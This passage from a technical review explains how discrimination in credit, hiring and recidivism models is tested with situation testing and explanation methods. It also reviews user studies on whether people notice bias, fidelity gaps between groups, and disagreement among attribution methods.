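With so few neighbours, a difference this large could be a coincidence. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, add a confidence interval whose lower limit, at the usual 5% significance level, is

Δp − 1.645 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/k]

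where p₁ and p₂ are the shares refused inside and outside the protected group, and Δp is the difference between them. For the refused applicant, the lower limit is −7 points, so the evidence is too weak. If the lender had found the same shares among 15 neighbours from each group, it would be +13 points and the difference would be statistically significant. Alvarez and Ruggieri mention that legal situation tests commonly use 30.

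Luong, Ruggieri and Turini propose two uses for the flags. The first is to fit a simple model to the flagged and unflagged cases to find out what kinds of people the discrimination affects. The second is to change the decisions in flagged cases before training a new model on the data, so that it does not learn from the original decisions.

### Which differences should count?

The result of a situation test depends on how it measures the distance between people. When the lender matches people only on income and late payments, a typical neighbour from A has lived at their address for seven years, scores 549 and gets the loan. If the lender also matches on years at the address, the nearest neighbours from A earn about 36,000 and have lived at their address for about three years. They score about 489, the lender refuses them too, and the 40-point difference disappears.

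The formula and the applicant are the same whether or not the distance includes years at the address. Whoever runs the test has to decide beforehand whether a longer stay justifies better treatment, and include those years if it does or leave them out if it doesn't. The test therefore cannot settle that question.

Even people who agree on which predictors to include can disagree about how to weigh them. Alvarez and Ruggieri use the same distance as the 2011 paper, which is the average difference between two people across the predictors. For a numerical predictor, the difference is divided by the gap between the highest and lowest values in the data. For a categorical one, it is 0 if the categories match and 1 if they do not. If stays in the lender's data range from 0 to 20 years and late payments from 0 to 4, a four-year difference in length of stay counts as 4/20 = 0.2, slightly less than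 the 0.25 for one late payment. If a single applicant had lived at their address for 40 years, the same four years would count as only 0.1, which could change other applicants' neighbours.

Dwork and colleagues want the distance to be public and open to revision, and they expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. Ruggieri, Giannotti and colleagues likewise argue in *Opening the black box*, a primer on detecting discrimination, that data scientists should not decide alone how to turn differences between people into a formula.

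Some researchers try to learn the distance instead. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) does so with human supervision. One of its tests measures how often the learned distance contradicts the judgement that one defendant is more like a second than a third. Lenders and Calders developed an algorithm that learns a weight for each predictor from data, according to *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024).

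Learning a distance from past decisions can be circular. If the lender has always rewarded long stays, a distance fitted to its decisions is likely to treat length of stay as an important difference. The same problem arises when the model itself determines who is similar. Plumb and colleagues weight each training case by how often the trees in a random forest sort it into the same final group as the person's case. People whom a model groups together tend to be alike in whatever it relies on, including proxies. Such neighbours can help explain a prediction, but they are poor for testing whether the model should rely on those predictors.

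### Adjusting the person's record first

Matching on years at the address ignores the possibility that the applicant's stay is short because they belong to group B. Alvarez and Ruggieri's counterfactual situation testing takes this into account. It still uses the person's own record to search for neighbours inside the protected group, but it searches outside the group using an adjusted record, the same one that a causal model produces for a test of counterfactual fairness.

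If group membership affects both income and length of stay, the search in A finds people with an income of about 38,000 and seven years at the address. They get the loan, while the applicant's closest neighbours in B do not, so the test flags the case. If group membership affects neither predictor, the adjusted record is the same as the original, so the test gives the same result as an ordinary situation test matched on all three predictors.

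A counterfactual fairness test compares only two decisions, one for a person and one for their imaginary counterpart. Checking the decisions for real people whose records are similar to either one shows whether those two decisions are typical.

Alvarez and Ruggieri tried the method on 5,000 simulated loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. The simulation reduced women's salaries by $15,000 on average and also lowered their bank balances. The bank did not consider sex and approved anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeded $225,000. In an earlier version of the study, *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023), the bank refused 60.9% of women and 39.2% of men. Adjusting the women's records lowered their refusal rate to 38.7%.

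With 15 neighbours from each group, ordinary situation testing flagged 55 women and the counterfactual version flagged 288, including all of the 55. The averages for the women whom only the counterfactual version flagged explain the difference:

| | Women near the applicant's record | Men near the applicant's record | Men near the adjusted record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $86,332 | $85,911 | $96,898 |
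| Bank balance | $24,734 | $24,790 | $28,677 |
| Share refused | 92% | 99% | 5% |

The bank refused almost all men with the same salary and balance as these women, so the ordinary test found no unfairness. The counterfactual version compared the women with better-paid men, most of whom got a loan.

This shows that the method can recover an effect that the researchers built into the data and described correctly in the causal model, but a real lender would not know the correct model. Alvarez and Ruggieri see the model as something for the people involved to agree on, and they concede that searching for indirect discrimination in a setting known to be biased can sound like a self-fulfilling prophecy.

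The 288 cases also do not show that the bank wrongly refused 288 women. The researchers tested every woman, whatever decision she had received, and the simulation did not include repayment. Lower pay, whatever its cause, may make a loan harder to repay. Alvarez and Ruggieri therefore treat a flag as initial evidence, which a bank could answer by showing a business need for using salary and balance.

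In an experiment with real records of 21,790 law school applicants and an invented admission rule, the gap between the methods depended on the protected attribute. The counterfactual version flagged 256 non-white applicants, while the ordinary test flagged 33. For women, the figures were 78 and 77.

Alvarez and Ruggieri also compared two ways of testing for discrimination against non-white women. Only eight women were flagged in both the test for race and the test for sex, but 130 were flagged when the researchers treated non-white women as a single group. They take this as support for legal scholars who want European law to recognise discrimination against such combined groups. But requiring women to be flagged in both tests is strict, and many of those flagged only as members of the combined group would have been flagged in a test for race alone. Among these women, the test for race found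 a large average difference in refusals (93% against 23%), while the test for sex found almost none (96% against 94%).

### Newer ways of using neighbours

An auditor who can pick any set of neighbours can usually find one that shows bias and another that does not. *Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection* (Ayoobi, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) sets three requirements that limit this choice. Two of them are that a neighbourhood must be large enough and must not leave out people who lie between two of its members. For example, a set containing otherwise identical applicants with three and seven years at their address must also include those with five.

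It should also contain enough people from both groups. Ayoobi and colleagues measure this by entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the protected group's share of the neighbourhood. H is 1 when the groups are equal in size, about 0.35 when only one of 15 neighbours belongs to the protected group, and 0 when none does.

Their method then treats the evidence as a debate. A lower rate of favourable decisions for the protected group counts as an argument that the model is biased, and a failed requirement counts as an objection that weakens that argument. The method combines the arguments from several neighbourhoods, such as the 10 and the 100 people closest to a defendant in the COMPAS data. It consistently outperformed an earlier argument-based method in tests on deliberately biased models, models trained on real data and a version of ChatGPT.

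Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, use situation testing while a model is in operation. Their system, IFAC, first searches for subgroups that the model may be treating unfairly. In their example, the model predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree but only 40% of other people with one. When a new person belongs to such a subgroup, IFAC runs a situation test on the prediction. What happens next also depends on how confident the model is:

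| | Confident prediction | Uncertain prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of unfairness | Keep it | Send it to a human reviewer |
| Possibly unfair | Send it to a human reviewer | Reverse it automatically |

The reviewer sees the subgroup and the neighbours that raised the suspicion, and can judge whether the difference is justified. But nobody reviews the predictions in the bottom right cell, which are both suspicious and uncertain. Lenders and colleagues argue that these are probably wrong. IFAC also reverses some confident predictions if there are too many for the reviewers to handle, so an unsuitable distance measure could change decisions without anyone noticing.

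*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Trivedi and Tan, 2025) presents HyFair, which searches for records, real or hypothetical, that differ only in protected attributes but receive very different results. It uses mathematical solvers that can prove that a model contains no such pair, which checking a sample of people cannot do. A random search then looks for clusters of severe violations, which a check of single pairs can miss. Trivedi and Tan found substantial clusters in some of the models they tested and few or none in others. Like the flip test, HyFair would miss the effect of years at the address in the invented lender's formula.

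### Too few neighbours, or the wrong ones

Small groups make every version of situation testing less reliable. If the lender had records of only 20 people from group B, a test with 15 neighbours would have to include three quarters of them, whatever their incomes. The lender could set a maximum distance, but might then find only two or three neighbours, too few to rule out chance.

A large k causes a different problem, because the neighbours become less similar to the person as k grows. Once they include everyone, the test only compares the two groups' overall refusal rates. In the simulated loan data, raising k from 15 to 250 increased the number of women flagged by the ordinary test from 55 to 204. Part of that increase may come from comparing people who are not much alike.

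Records can also make people look more similar or different than they are. Ruggieri and colleagues point out that the data should contain every characteristic that may legitimately affect the decision, but rarely do, partly because of data protection rules. If the lender's managers considered savings but did not record them, two neighbours with different savings would look the same, and a justified difference in treatment could look like discrimination.

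Data errors can also hide discrimination. Because the lender's staff entered zero years at the address for people from abroad, the test would match someone in B who had lived at their address for six years to people in A who had only just moved in. The lender would refuse them all, and the test would show no difference.

Past decisions may share the bias of the one under review. A lender could truthfully tell the refused applicant that it had turned down everyone with a similar income and a three-year stay. This would show that the lender applies its rule consistently, but not that the rule is fair. The neighbours' repayment records may not help, because they may be biased too.

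### Other people's data

A case-based explanation shows one person's financial record to another. In the table at the start of this section, each row contains an income, a length of stay, a credit decision and sometimes a default. An applicant who knows that a colleague earns 37,000 and has lived in the same flat for nine years might recognise the third row and learn that the colleague defaulted. Removing names does not prevent this, and every extra predictor makes people easier to identify.

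The lender could show the records only to an auditor and tell the applicant what share of the neighbours it refused. But if it refused all 15 neighbours and the applicant can guess who one of them is, the percentage reveals that person's refusal. Adding random noise to the percentage would help, but in a group of 15 each person accounts for almost 7 percentage points, so noise large enough to hide a single decision would make the comparison much less informative. The lender could instead show prototypes, which Fragkathoulas and colleagues describe as cases that represent a whole class, and choose them from people who have agreed to have their records shown.

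Artificial neighbours avoid the problem of showing a stranger's record. Ruggieri and colleagues describe LORE, which, like LIME, tests the model on artificial people similar to the applicant, but summarises the results as rules. In one of their examples, the model gives a bad credit rating to 75% of the African-American neighbours with an income of up to 1,500 and to 25% of other neighbours in that income range. This three-to-one ratio suggests discrimination in that income range, even if the neighbours as a whole show little sign of it.

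Generating artificial neighbours requires access to the model, while searching past cases requires only a record of its decisions. Artificial neighbours also have no repayment history, so they can show how the model would treat someone similar to the applicant, but not whether that person would have repaid the loan.

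## Do people notice unfairness when they read an explanation?

An explanation can expose unfairness only if somebody reads it and sees the problem. To test whether people do, some researchers ask them how fair a decision seems. Others plant a fault in a model and check whether people find it.

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments asking people how just they found algorithmic decisions in invented scenarios. They introduced four styles of explanation that later researchers reused. The style mattered mainly when people could compare several. When people saw the same style repeatedly, differences between the scenarios obscured any effect of the explanation. Participants also objected to being judged by generalisations at all, which no style of explanation could change.

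These results are hard to interpret because the explanations did not come from a real model. They also described different cases, so an explanation style could seem fairer only because it came with a more acceptable decision.

### Four explanations of the same prediction

*Explaining Models* avoided both problems by using a program to generate all four styles from a working model. The researchers trained a logistic regression on the Broward County COMPAS data to predict reoffending from race, age, type of charge, prior convictions and juvenile convictions.

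They trained the model once on the original data and once on data altered to reduce racial bias. With the original data, race had a coefficient of 0.177, so being Black raised a defendant's estimated odds of reoffending by about 19%. With the altered data, the coefficient was −0.036, which lowered the odds by about 4%.

Even the larger effect changes the prediction only for defendants close to the cut-off. The researchers found that switching the defendant's race reversed the original model's prediction in 23 of roughly 1,000 test cases.

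In September 2018, 160 American crowd workers each saw one version of the model and one style of explanation. For each of six defendants, two of them from the race-dependent cases, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the software had made its prediction fairly.

| Style | Kind | What participants saw |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Global | A row of plus or minus signs for each predictor, showing how strongly it raises or lowers the predicted risk |
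| Demographic | Global | For each category, such as an age band, the share of past defendants who had the predicted outcome |
| Sensitivity | Local | The changes to this defendant's record that would reverse the prediction |
| Case-based | Local | The share of past defendants with an identical record who had the predicted outcome, or the most similar defendant if there was no exact match |

Participants rated the race-dependent predictions as less fair than the others, and the original model as less fair than the debiased one. The difference between race-dependent and other predictions was larger with the local explanations, probably because participants could read directly in the sensitivity style that the prediction would have changed if the defendant had been white, whereas those reading the plus and minus signs had to work out that race had changed the prediction for this defendant.

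The statistical support for the advantage of local explanations is modest. Of the four possible pairings of a local style with a global one, only sensitivity and influence differed significantly at the usual 5% level (p = 0.02). Two others came close (both p = 0.07), and the paper reports no significant difference between case-based and demographic explanations.

The researchers also expected the sensitivity style to stand out most when the model was biased. They found no sign of this in their initial analysis (p = 0.66). The effect appeared only after they accounted for whether participants thought it fair to use race to predict crime (p = 0.03). They arrived at this analysis by trying several versions and dropping non-significant terms, so the result needs confirmation in a new sample.

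About a third of participants considered race a fair or neutral factor, and these participants did not rate the original model as less fair than the debiased one. They may have understood that race had changed the prediction and not minded. A high fairness rating therefore doesn't show that someone missed the discrimination.

A low rating doesn't show that someone noticed the unfairness, either. All the race-dependent cases were borderline, and the original model's confidence in its prediction averaged only 52%. One participant who saw a case-based explanation complained that the software had compared the defendant with only 22 others, of whom little more than half had reoffended. This objection to thin evidence would apply equally if race had played no part. Near-even splits were common. For 24% of the test cases, between 45% and 55% of the people with identical records had the predicted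 outcome.

Participants who already trusted machine learning gave higher fairness ratings when they saw a global explanation, particularly the influence style. An organisation that published a global explanation might reassure these people whether or not its model was fair.

### Better understanding and lower trust

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, measured people's understanding separately from their opinions about fairness. They showed 818 people, most without machine learning expertise, explanations of a model that recommended whether to grant loans. The original model was very unfair, recommending loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. Participants saw seven scenarios, including one with a man and a woman who differed only in sex and got different recommendations.

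Six groups each saw the output of a different explanation tool. Participants had to say what the model would decide, which predictor mattered most and which ones pushed towards approval or refusal. They did best with LIME (an average score of 41) and the other tools that display each predictor's contribution. They did much worse with Anchors (23), which gives if-then rules, and with ceteris-paribus profiles (24), which plot how the prediction would change with each predictor.

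People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, although the correlation was weak (−0.28). Kaufman and colleagues attribute this to perceived bias. Each additional point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives about 0.63 fewer points of trust per point of comprehension. Once the analysis accounted for perceived bias, comprehension had no significant effect on trust.

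Three experiments, each changing one thing, tested whether these links were causal. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small and 0.8 as large.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding exact values to the curves | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the unfair model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
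| Replacing a simple chart of the unfair model with a more complicated one | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The last row is the most worrying. With the complicated chart, people understood individual predictions about as well, but they saw less bias in the same unfair model and trusted it more.

The middle row is the best test of whether people can tell unfair models from fair ones. If the scores followed bell curves, a difference of 0.33 would mean that a random person who saw the unfair model reported more bias than a random person who saw the fairer one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is a weak effect, given that the unfair model recommended loans for men 17 times as often as for women.

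One reason is that some people also called the fairer model discriminatory, because its predictors included sex and age. All 19 non-binary participants across the surveys considered the model discriminatory, whichever version they saw. Someone who objects to every model that lists sex will be right about the unfair model without learning anything from the explanation. The same person would probably judge the invented lender's formula fair, because it does not list group.

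Self-interest had a much larger effect than chart design. People's trust in the model was 1.26 standard deviations higher when they expected it to give them a loan or agreed that it should refuse them. They also saw less bias in it.

### Accurate information that hides a discriminatory rule

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested more directly whether people notice discrimination. They built a model whose only rule is that Black men fail the American bar exam and everyone else passes. It was 93.7% accurate, slightly worse than predicting that everyone would pass (94.8%).

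The 83 participants each read eight candidates' profiles along with the model's predictions, and judged whether each candidate would pass. One group saw little else, a second also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw those figures plus charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of the three most similar past candidates. Everything on the screen was true, but it distracted from the rule. For example, the profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, and only a fraction of Black men had really failed.

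Participants who saw all the information agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other two groups. They also trusted it more than the group with the least information did, with an average trust score of 25 compared with 17. In the least-informed group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the groups with more information. Only three of the 83 participants partly identified what drove the predictions, and nobody described the rule correctly.

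With fewer than 30 people per group, the percentages are uncertain. Correll and colleagues also deliberately chose unhelpful extra information and left out predictor importance, which would have shown that the model used only race and gender, so the experiment does not show that a relevant explanation would have failed. But a lender could get a similar effect without lying by publishing its overall accuracy, the size of its data set and a few well-chosen neighbours.

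### Spotting mistakes in credit decisions

Relevant information can also make some faults harder to see. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this from the largest of these experiments, run for the Financial Conduct Authority, the British financial regulator. The experiment tested whether people can detect errors, not discrimination, and none of its planted errors concerned a protected attribute.

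The researchers asked 8,860 British adults to imagine that they had applied for credit. Each person judged the same five decisions, accepting those that seemed correct and challenging the others, and earned money for right answers. Two decisions were correct. In another, the lender had recorded a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. The remaining two contained faults in the model's logic. The model refused one applicant, who had an income of £180,000, solely because of debt collection accounts, and refused another without using their income of £280,000 in the decision.

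Participants received one of four explanations at random:

- **All data:** every piece of data available to the model, its source and the average for past applicants
- **Predictors:** only the predictors the model had used, with their importance and whether they helped or hurt
- **Combined:** the predictors the model had used, with their importance, sources and averages
- **Combined with rule:** the same, plus the exact rule behind the decision

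The table shows the percentage of correct judgements with the all-data explanation and the difference, in percentage points, with each of the others.

| | All data | Predictors | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Too much weight on one predictor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
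| Relevant predictor ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Confident they could challenge a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Almost everyone spotted the wrong data, and two of the shorter lists helped slightly. But people who learned how the model worked were less likely to challenge its faulty logic. A general reluctance to challenge refusals does not explain this, because the all-data group did not wrongly challenge the correct refusal more often than these people did.

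Adding the exact rule had the most harmful effect. With the rule, 59% of people challenged the excessive weight on one predictor, compared with 71% for the same explanation without it. Belton and colleagues suggest that once people see a rule, they check whether the lender followed it and stop asking whether it is a good rule. The results fit this theory, though the experiment was not designed to test it.

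The all-data group made the best judgments overall but was the least confident. Only 62% of its members thought they had enough information, and the figure was 12 to 16 percentage points higher in the other groups. A lender that chose between explanations by asking customers which they preferred could therefore pick one that made them worse at challenging its decisions.

The logic errors are an imperfect test because the researchers counted a decision as wrong if it disagreed with their own simplified prediction of who would miss a payment. Someone who thinks lenders should refuse anybody with recent debt collections, whatever the person's income, isn't clearly mistaken. The researchers also used only one example of each error, so the results may depend on these particular applicants.

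Still, an unfair proxy is more like faulty logic than wrong data. The applicant refused by the invented lender could use the formula to confirm the score of 489, but to notice the unfairness would have to ask why a year at an address should be worth 15 points.

### Passing bias from a model to its users

People who work with a biased model may adopt its bias without noticing. Kuhl and Bush (2025) studied this in *When Bias Backfires* by asking participants to act as hiring managers and choose between pairs of candidates. Each candidate had a photograph and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. Participants made 20 choices alone, 20 with recommendations from what they believed was an AI system, and 20 more alone.

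When a pair contained a man and a woman, the system always recommended the man to half of the participants and the woman to the other half. Some participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that the system would have recommended the other candidate if that person's education score had been higher. This was false for mixed pairs, because gender alone determined the recommendation. None of the explanations mentioned gender.

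Only eight of the 294 people in the main analysis reported any systematic bias. More may have noticed it, since people had to bring it up themselves when answering an optional question about the tool. A direct question about gender might have produced more reports, but also more guesses.

The recommendations nevertheless affected later choices. Kuhl and Bush compared choices before and after the AI phase, using only pairs whose total scores were equal. People who had seen no explanations shifted towards the gender the system favoured, while those who had seen counterfactual explanations shifted towards the other gender. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.003), but the analysis covered only 130 people in four groups.

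Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations made people vaguely aware of the bias, so that they overcompensated. That would be a mixed success, because favouring women after seeing a system favour men is also unequal treatment. The explanations also did not protect candidates while the system was in use. Participants followed between 63% and 75% of its recommendations, with no significant difference between those with and without explanations.

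A more informative explanation might show explicitly that a system is biased. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this with 48 Americans who decided whether to grant parole to people from an altered version of the COMPAS data. Black and white candidates had the same criminal histories and reoffended equally often, as did men and women. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing which racial group the AI disadvantaged and how much each predictor contributed to the gap.

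Daish and colleagues invented both the recommendations and the charts. For each participant, they calculated the difference between two groups' parole refusal rates, ignoring which group had the higher rate. The average difference fell with each form of help, and they concluded that the charts made decisions fairer.

However, participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and chance produces larger differences when there are fewer decisions. The bottom row of the table gives the average difference for someone who tosses a coin for every case.

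| Difference in refusals (points) | Alone, 8 decisions | With recommendations, 16 decisions | With charts, 32 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between Black and white candidates | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Between men and women | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Expected from tossing a coin | 27.3 | 19.6 | 14.0 |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers would not distort the results. But the racial differences are almost exactly what coin flips would produce, so the experiment provides little evidence that the charts reduced bias. It does show that the charts were hard to read. Even after an introductory video, participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and the disadvantaged group 60% of the time.

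### Would professionals do better?

Nearly all these participants were members of the public working through invented cases online. *Explaining Models* acknowledges that the real users of a recidivism score would be judges. A judge or loan officer has more experience and more at stake, but also has more cases to get through and may habitually rely on the score.

*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 human resources employees with 35 job seekers. Both groups used a dashboard showing four fairness measures, including the gap in suggestion rates and a flip test, for a system that suggests job vacancies. The researchers had built biases into the data. They asked each person to choose an attribute, such as age, and name the group that the system disadvantaged most.

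Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, usually "gender" instead of "women", and 14 were wrong. This is far better than the eight out of 294 in the hiring experiment, but the tasks were very different. In the dashboard study, the researchers told people to look for bias, and the dashboard displayed a score for every group, so participants could read off the answer without understanding the measures.

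Many participants did not understand the dashboard. The median score on a test of how it worked was 43% after they used it, up from 40% before. How well participants thought they understood it correlated only weakly with their scores (0.26). It correlated more strongly with how familiar they already were with fairness measures (0.51), although that familiarity did not reliably go with higher scores.

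The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers at finding the disadvantaged group or on the test. They knew about hiring but were not trained auditors, so it is still unclear how much specialist training would help. Time spent on the task predicted who found the right group, but test results did not. Perhaps more careful people simply took longer, but short online experiments may also underestimate what someone could find with a few days and access to the model.

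## When does an explanation give a false picture of fairness?

An explanation can mislead even a careful reader. It may describe the model inaccurately, or describe it accurately without showing whether the model treated anyone unfairly. Both can happen by accident, but people can also manipulate explanations to conceal bias, as *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* documents.

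### Explanations that fit one group better than another

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate model or a LIME formula matches the model it explains. One measure of it is the share of people for whom both give the same decision. An explanation can have high average fidelity but still match the model poorly for a small group.

Suppose 90% of the invented lender's applicants belong to group A, and a new model deducts 40 points per late payment from members of A but 80 from members of B. If late payments are equally common in both groups, a linear surrogate that does not use group membership will show a deduction of 44 points per late payment for everyone. This is 4 points too high for A and 36 points too low for B, and it hides the unequal treatment.

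Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such differences in four data sets. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each, then explained them with LIME, Shapley values and two kinds of surrogate model. The table shows the average difference in LIME's fidelity between groups, in percentage points.

| Predicted outcome | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
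|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Men and women | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | Men and women | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.3 | 2.4 |

LIME's formula is linear, which is probably why it suited the logistic regressions better. The smallest group did not always have the worst explanations.

Balagopalan and colleagues also prove how these errors affect an audit. If we count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and define the error as the explanation's answer minus the model's, then

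gap in the explanation = gap in the model + (mean error in A − mean error in B)

The invented lender approves 71% of A and 35% of B. If a surrogate approved 68% of A and 45% of B, its mean errors would be −3 and +10 points, and it would show a gap of 23 points instead of 36. Errors can also cancel out. If a surrogate wrongly approved as many people in B as it wrongly refused, it would match the group's approval rate but get many individual decisions wrong.

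Shapley values had no fidelity gap when the explanation covered every predictor, because they add up exactly to the model's output. Gaps appeared when the explanation covered only some predictors, as explanations often do to stay short. Even when the total is correct, the parts may not be informative, since marginal and conditional Shapley values can divide the same total differently.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a measure in which an auditor hides the predictors ranked most important in each person's explanation and records how much the model's accuracy falls. A large fall in group A and a small one in group B would suggest that the explanations identify the right predictors for A but not for B. However, accuracy may fall less in B because the model was less accurate there to begin with.

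The survey defines fair explanations more strictly, requiring that people with the same relevant characteristics get the same distribution of explanations, whatever their group. This is a doubtful test of whether an explanation is truthful. The surrogate with the 44-point deduction would pass because it gives the same explanation to everyone with the same record, while a truthful account of the 40-point and 80-point deductions would fail.

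Better explanation methods can help, but only to a degree. Balagopalan and colleagues retrained LIME to give more weight to cases it had got wrong, which narrowed the gaps for the neural networks on three data sets but not on the reoffending data. Weighting each group equally when fitting surrogate trees did not reliably help.

A gap in explanation quality between groups can come from the data or the model. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested this on artificial populations in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*. In one simulation, they excluded from the training data members of the disadvantaged group who had low values of a predictor. In others, they made the same predictor relate differently to the outcome in each group, or withheld a predictor that affected the outcome. All three changes widened the gap, especially for neural networks. If a lender's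 managers had approved only exceptional applicants from a disadvantaged group, the lender could therefore have trouble explaining its model's decisions about everyone else in that group.

### Methods and models that disagree

Two explanations can also rank the same predictors differently for the same decision. For the refused applicant, a comparison with all applicants puts years at the address first, then late payments and income, while a comparison with group B puts late payments ahead of years. Rank correlation measures how similar two orders are:

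ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of predictors, and d is how many places a predictor moves between the lists. ρ is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Two of the three predictors move by one place, so ρ is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5, although both lists are exact and describe the same formula.

Attribution methods commonly disagree this much. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks that found median rank correlations below 0.5, even between methods that people treat as interchangeable.

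The paper argues that many of these methods calculate different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. It recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the data into the same predictors. For example, one method might explain a score and the other a yes-or-no decision. It then recommends comparing how each method fills in unknown predictors. A method is unstable if rerunning it with the same settings produces different rankings.

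*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between explanation methods to predictors that depend on one another and to cases where the effect of one predictor can vary with the value of another. It therefore searches for regions of the data in which the explanations agree. For the model that penalises late payments only in some neighbourhoods, methods can split the deduction differently between the late payment and the neighbourhood. That disagreement disappears within each kind of neighbourhood.

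Changing the model can alter the explanation even if the decision stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the Shapley values of pairs of models that made the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons across 24 data sets, the rank correlation was below 0.5. Explanations tended to agree between models of the same type, but often did not between tree-based and linear models. In one illustration, both types rate a defendant as high risk, but the main factor is prior convictions in the tree-based model and age in the linear model.

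A linear model gives each predictor the same effect regardless of the others' values, whereas decision trees can learn that a predictor matters only in combination with another. Thackshanaramana argues that more data would not remove this difference. Explanations of the two models can differ and both be correct, because each describes its own model. Two models can also refuse the same applicant but give different scores, so their attributions divide up different numbers. A lender therefore cannot justify a neural network's refusal by explaining a simpler model that refused the same person.

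### An error somewhere nearby

An accurate explanation can reveal a real fault in a model without showing that the decision it explains was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) make this argument in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* on behalf of people who want to overturn a decision rather than get advice for their next application.

A decision tree trained on the German credit data refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also showed that asking for more money improved this applicant's chances. If the two requests deserve the same answer, the tree must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake might be the approval rather than the refusal.

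Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general point with an invented model that estimates each person's chance of repayment. When the true chance is below 50%, the estimate is twice the true chance, and when the true chance is above 50%, the estimate falls as the true chance rises. The model approves anyone whose estimated chance is above 50%.

| True chance of repayment | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
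|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 26% | 52% | Approve | Refuse |
| 60% | 80% | Approve | Approve |
| 65% | 70% | Approve | Approve |

The person in the first row could point out that someone almost identical was approved, yet the refusal is correct. In the last two rows, an applicant who is a better risk gets a lower estimate, but both decisions are right. The explanation therefore shows only that the model makes an error near the case, which is true of most models.

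An explanation can also violate an expectation that is mistaken. A lender may have good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. The German credit tree is also an extreme example. The researchers let it grow without limit, and it classified 68% of the test cases correctly, whereas approving everyone would have been correct in 70% of them.

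Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that bear on the decision itself. One is disagreement between equally good models. Building a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the training, so the same data and procedure can produce many models with similar accuracy. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, of which 60 refuse an applicant and 40 approve. If refusal is correct, 40% of the models are wrong, and if approval is correct, 60% are. In general,

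chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong ≥ the smaller of the two shares

The lender could then hardly claim that its data required a refusal. But the disagreement does not show that the applicant deserves a loan, and it will often arise because the applicant is close to the cut-off. Agreement is also weak evidence. If all 100 models learned from the same biased labels, they could all make the same mistake, and the formula would give only a lower bound of zero for the chance of error.

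Wrong input values are stronger evidence. If the lender recorded zero years at the address for someone who had lived there for six, the mistake lowered that person's score by 90 points. Applicants need to see their records and try out corrected values to find out whether an error changed the result. If the corrected record leads to approval, the lender can't defend the refusal without questioning its own model.

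The remaining kind is a relevant fact that the model did not use. A student accused of cheating might produce earlier drafts, and a loan applicant might produce ten years of rent receipts. The lender has no formula for weighing such evidence, so the applicant has to persuade a person that it matters. This could itself disadvantage people who have trouble getting documents or making their case.

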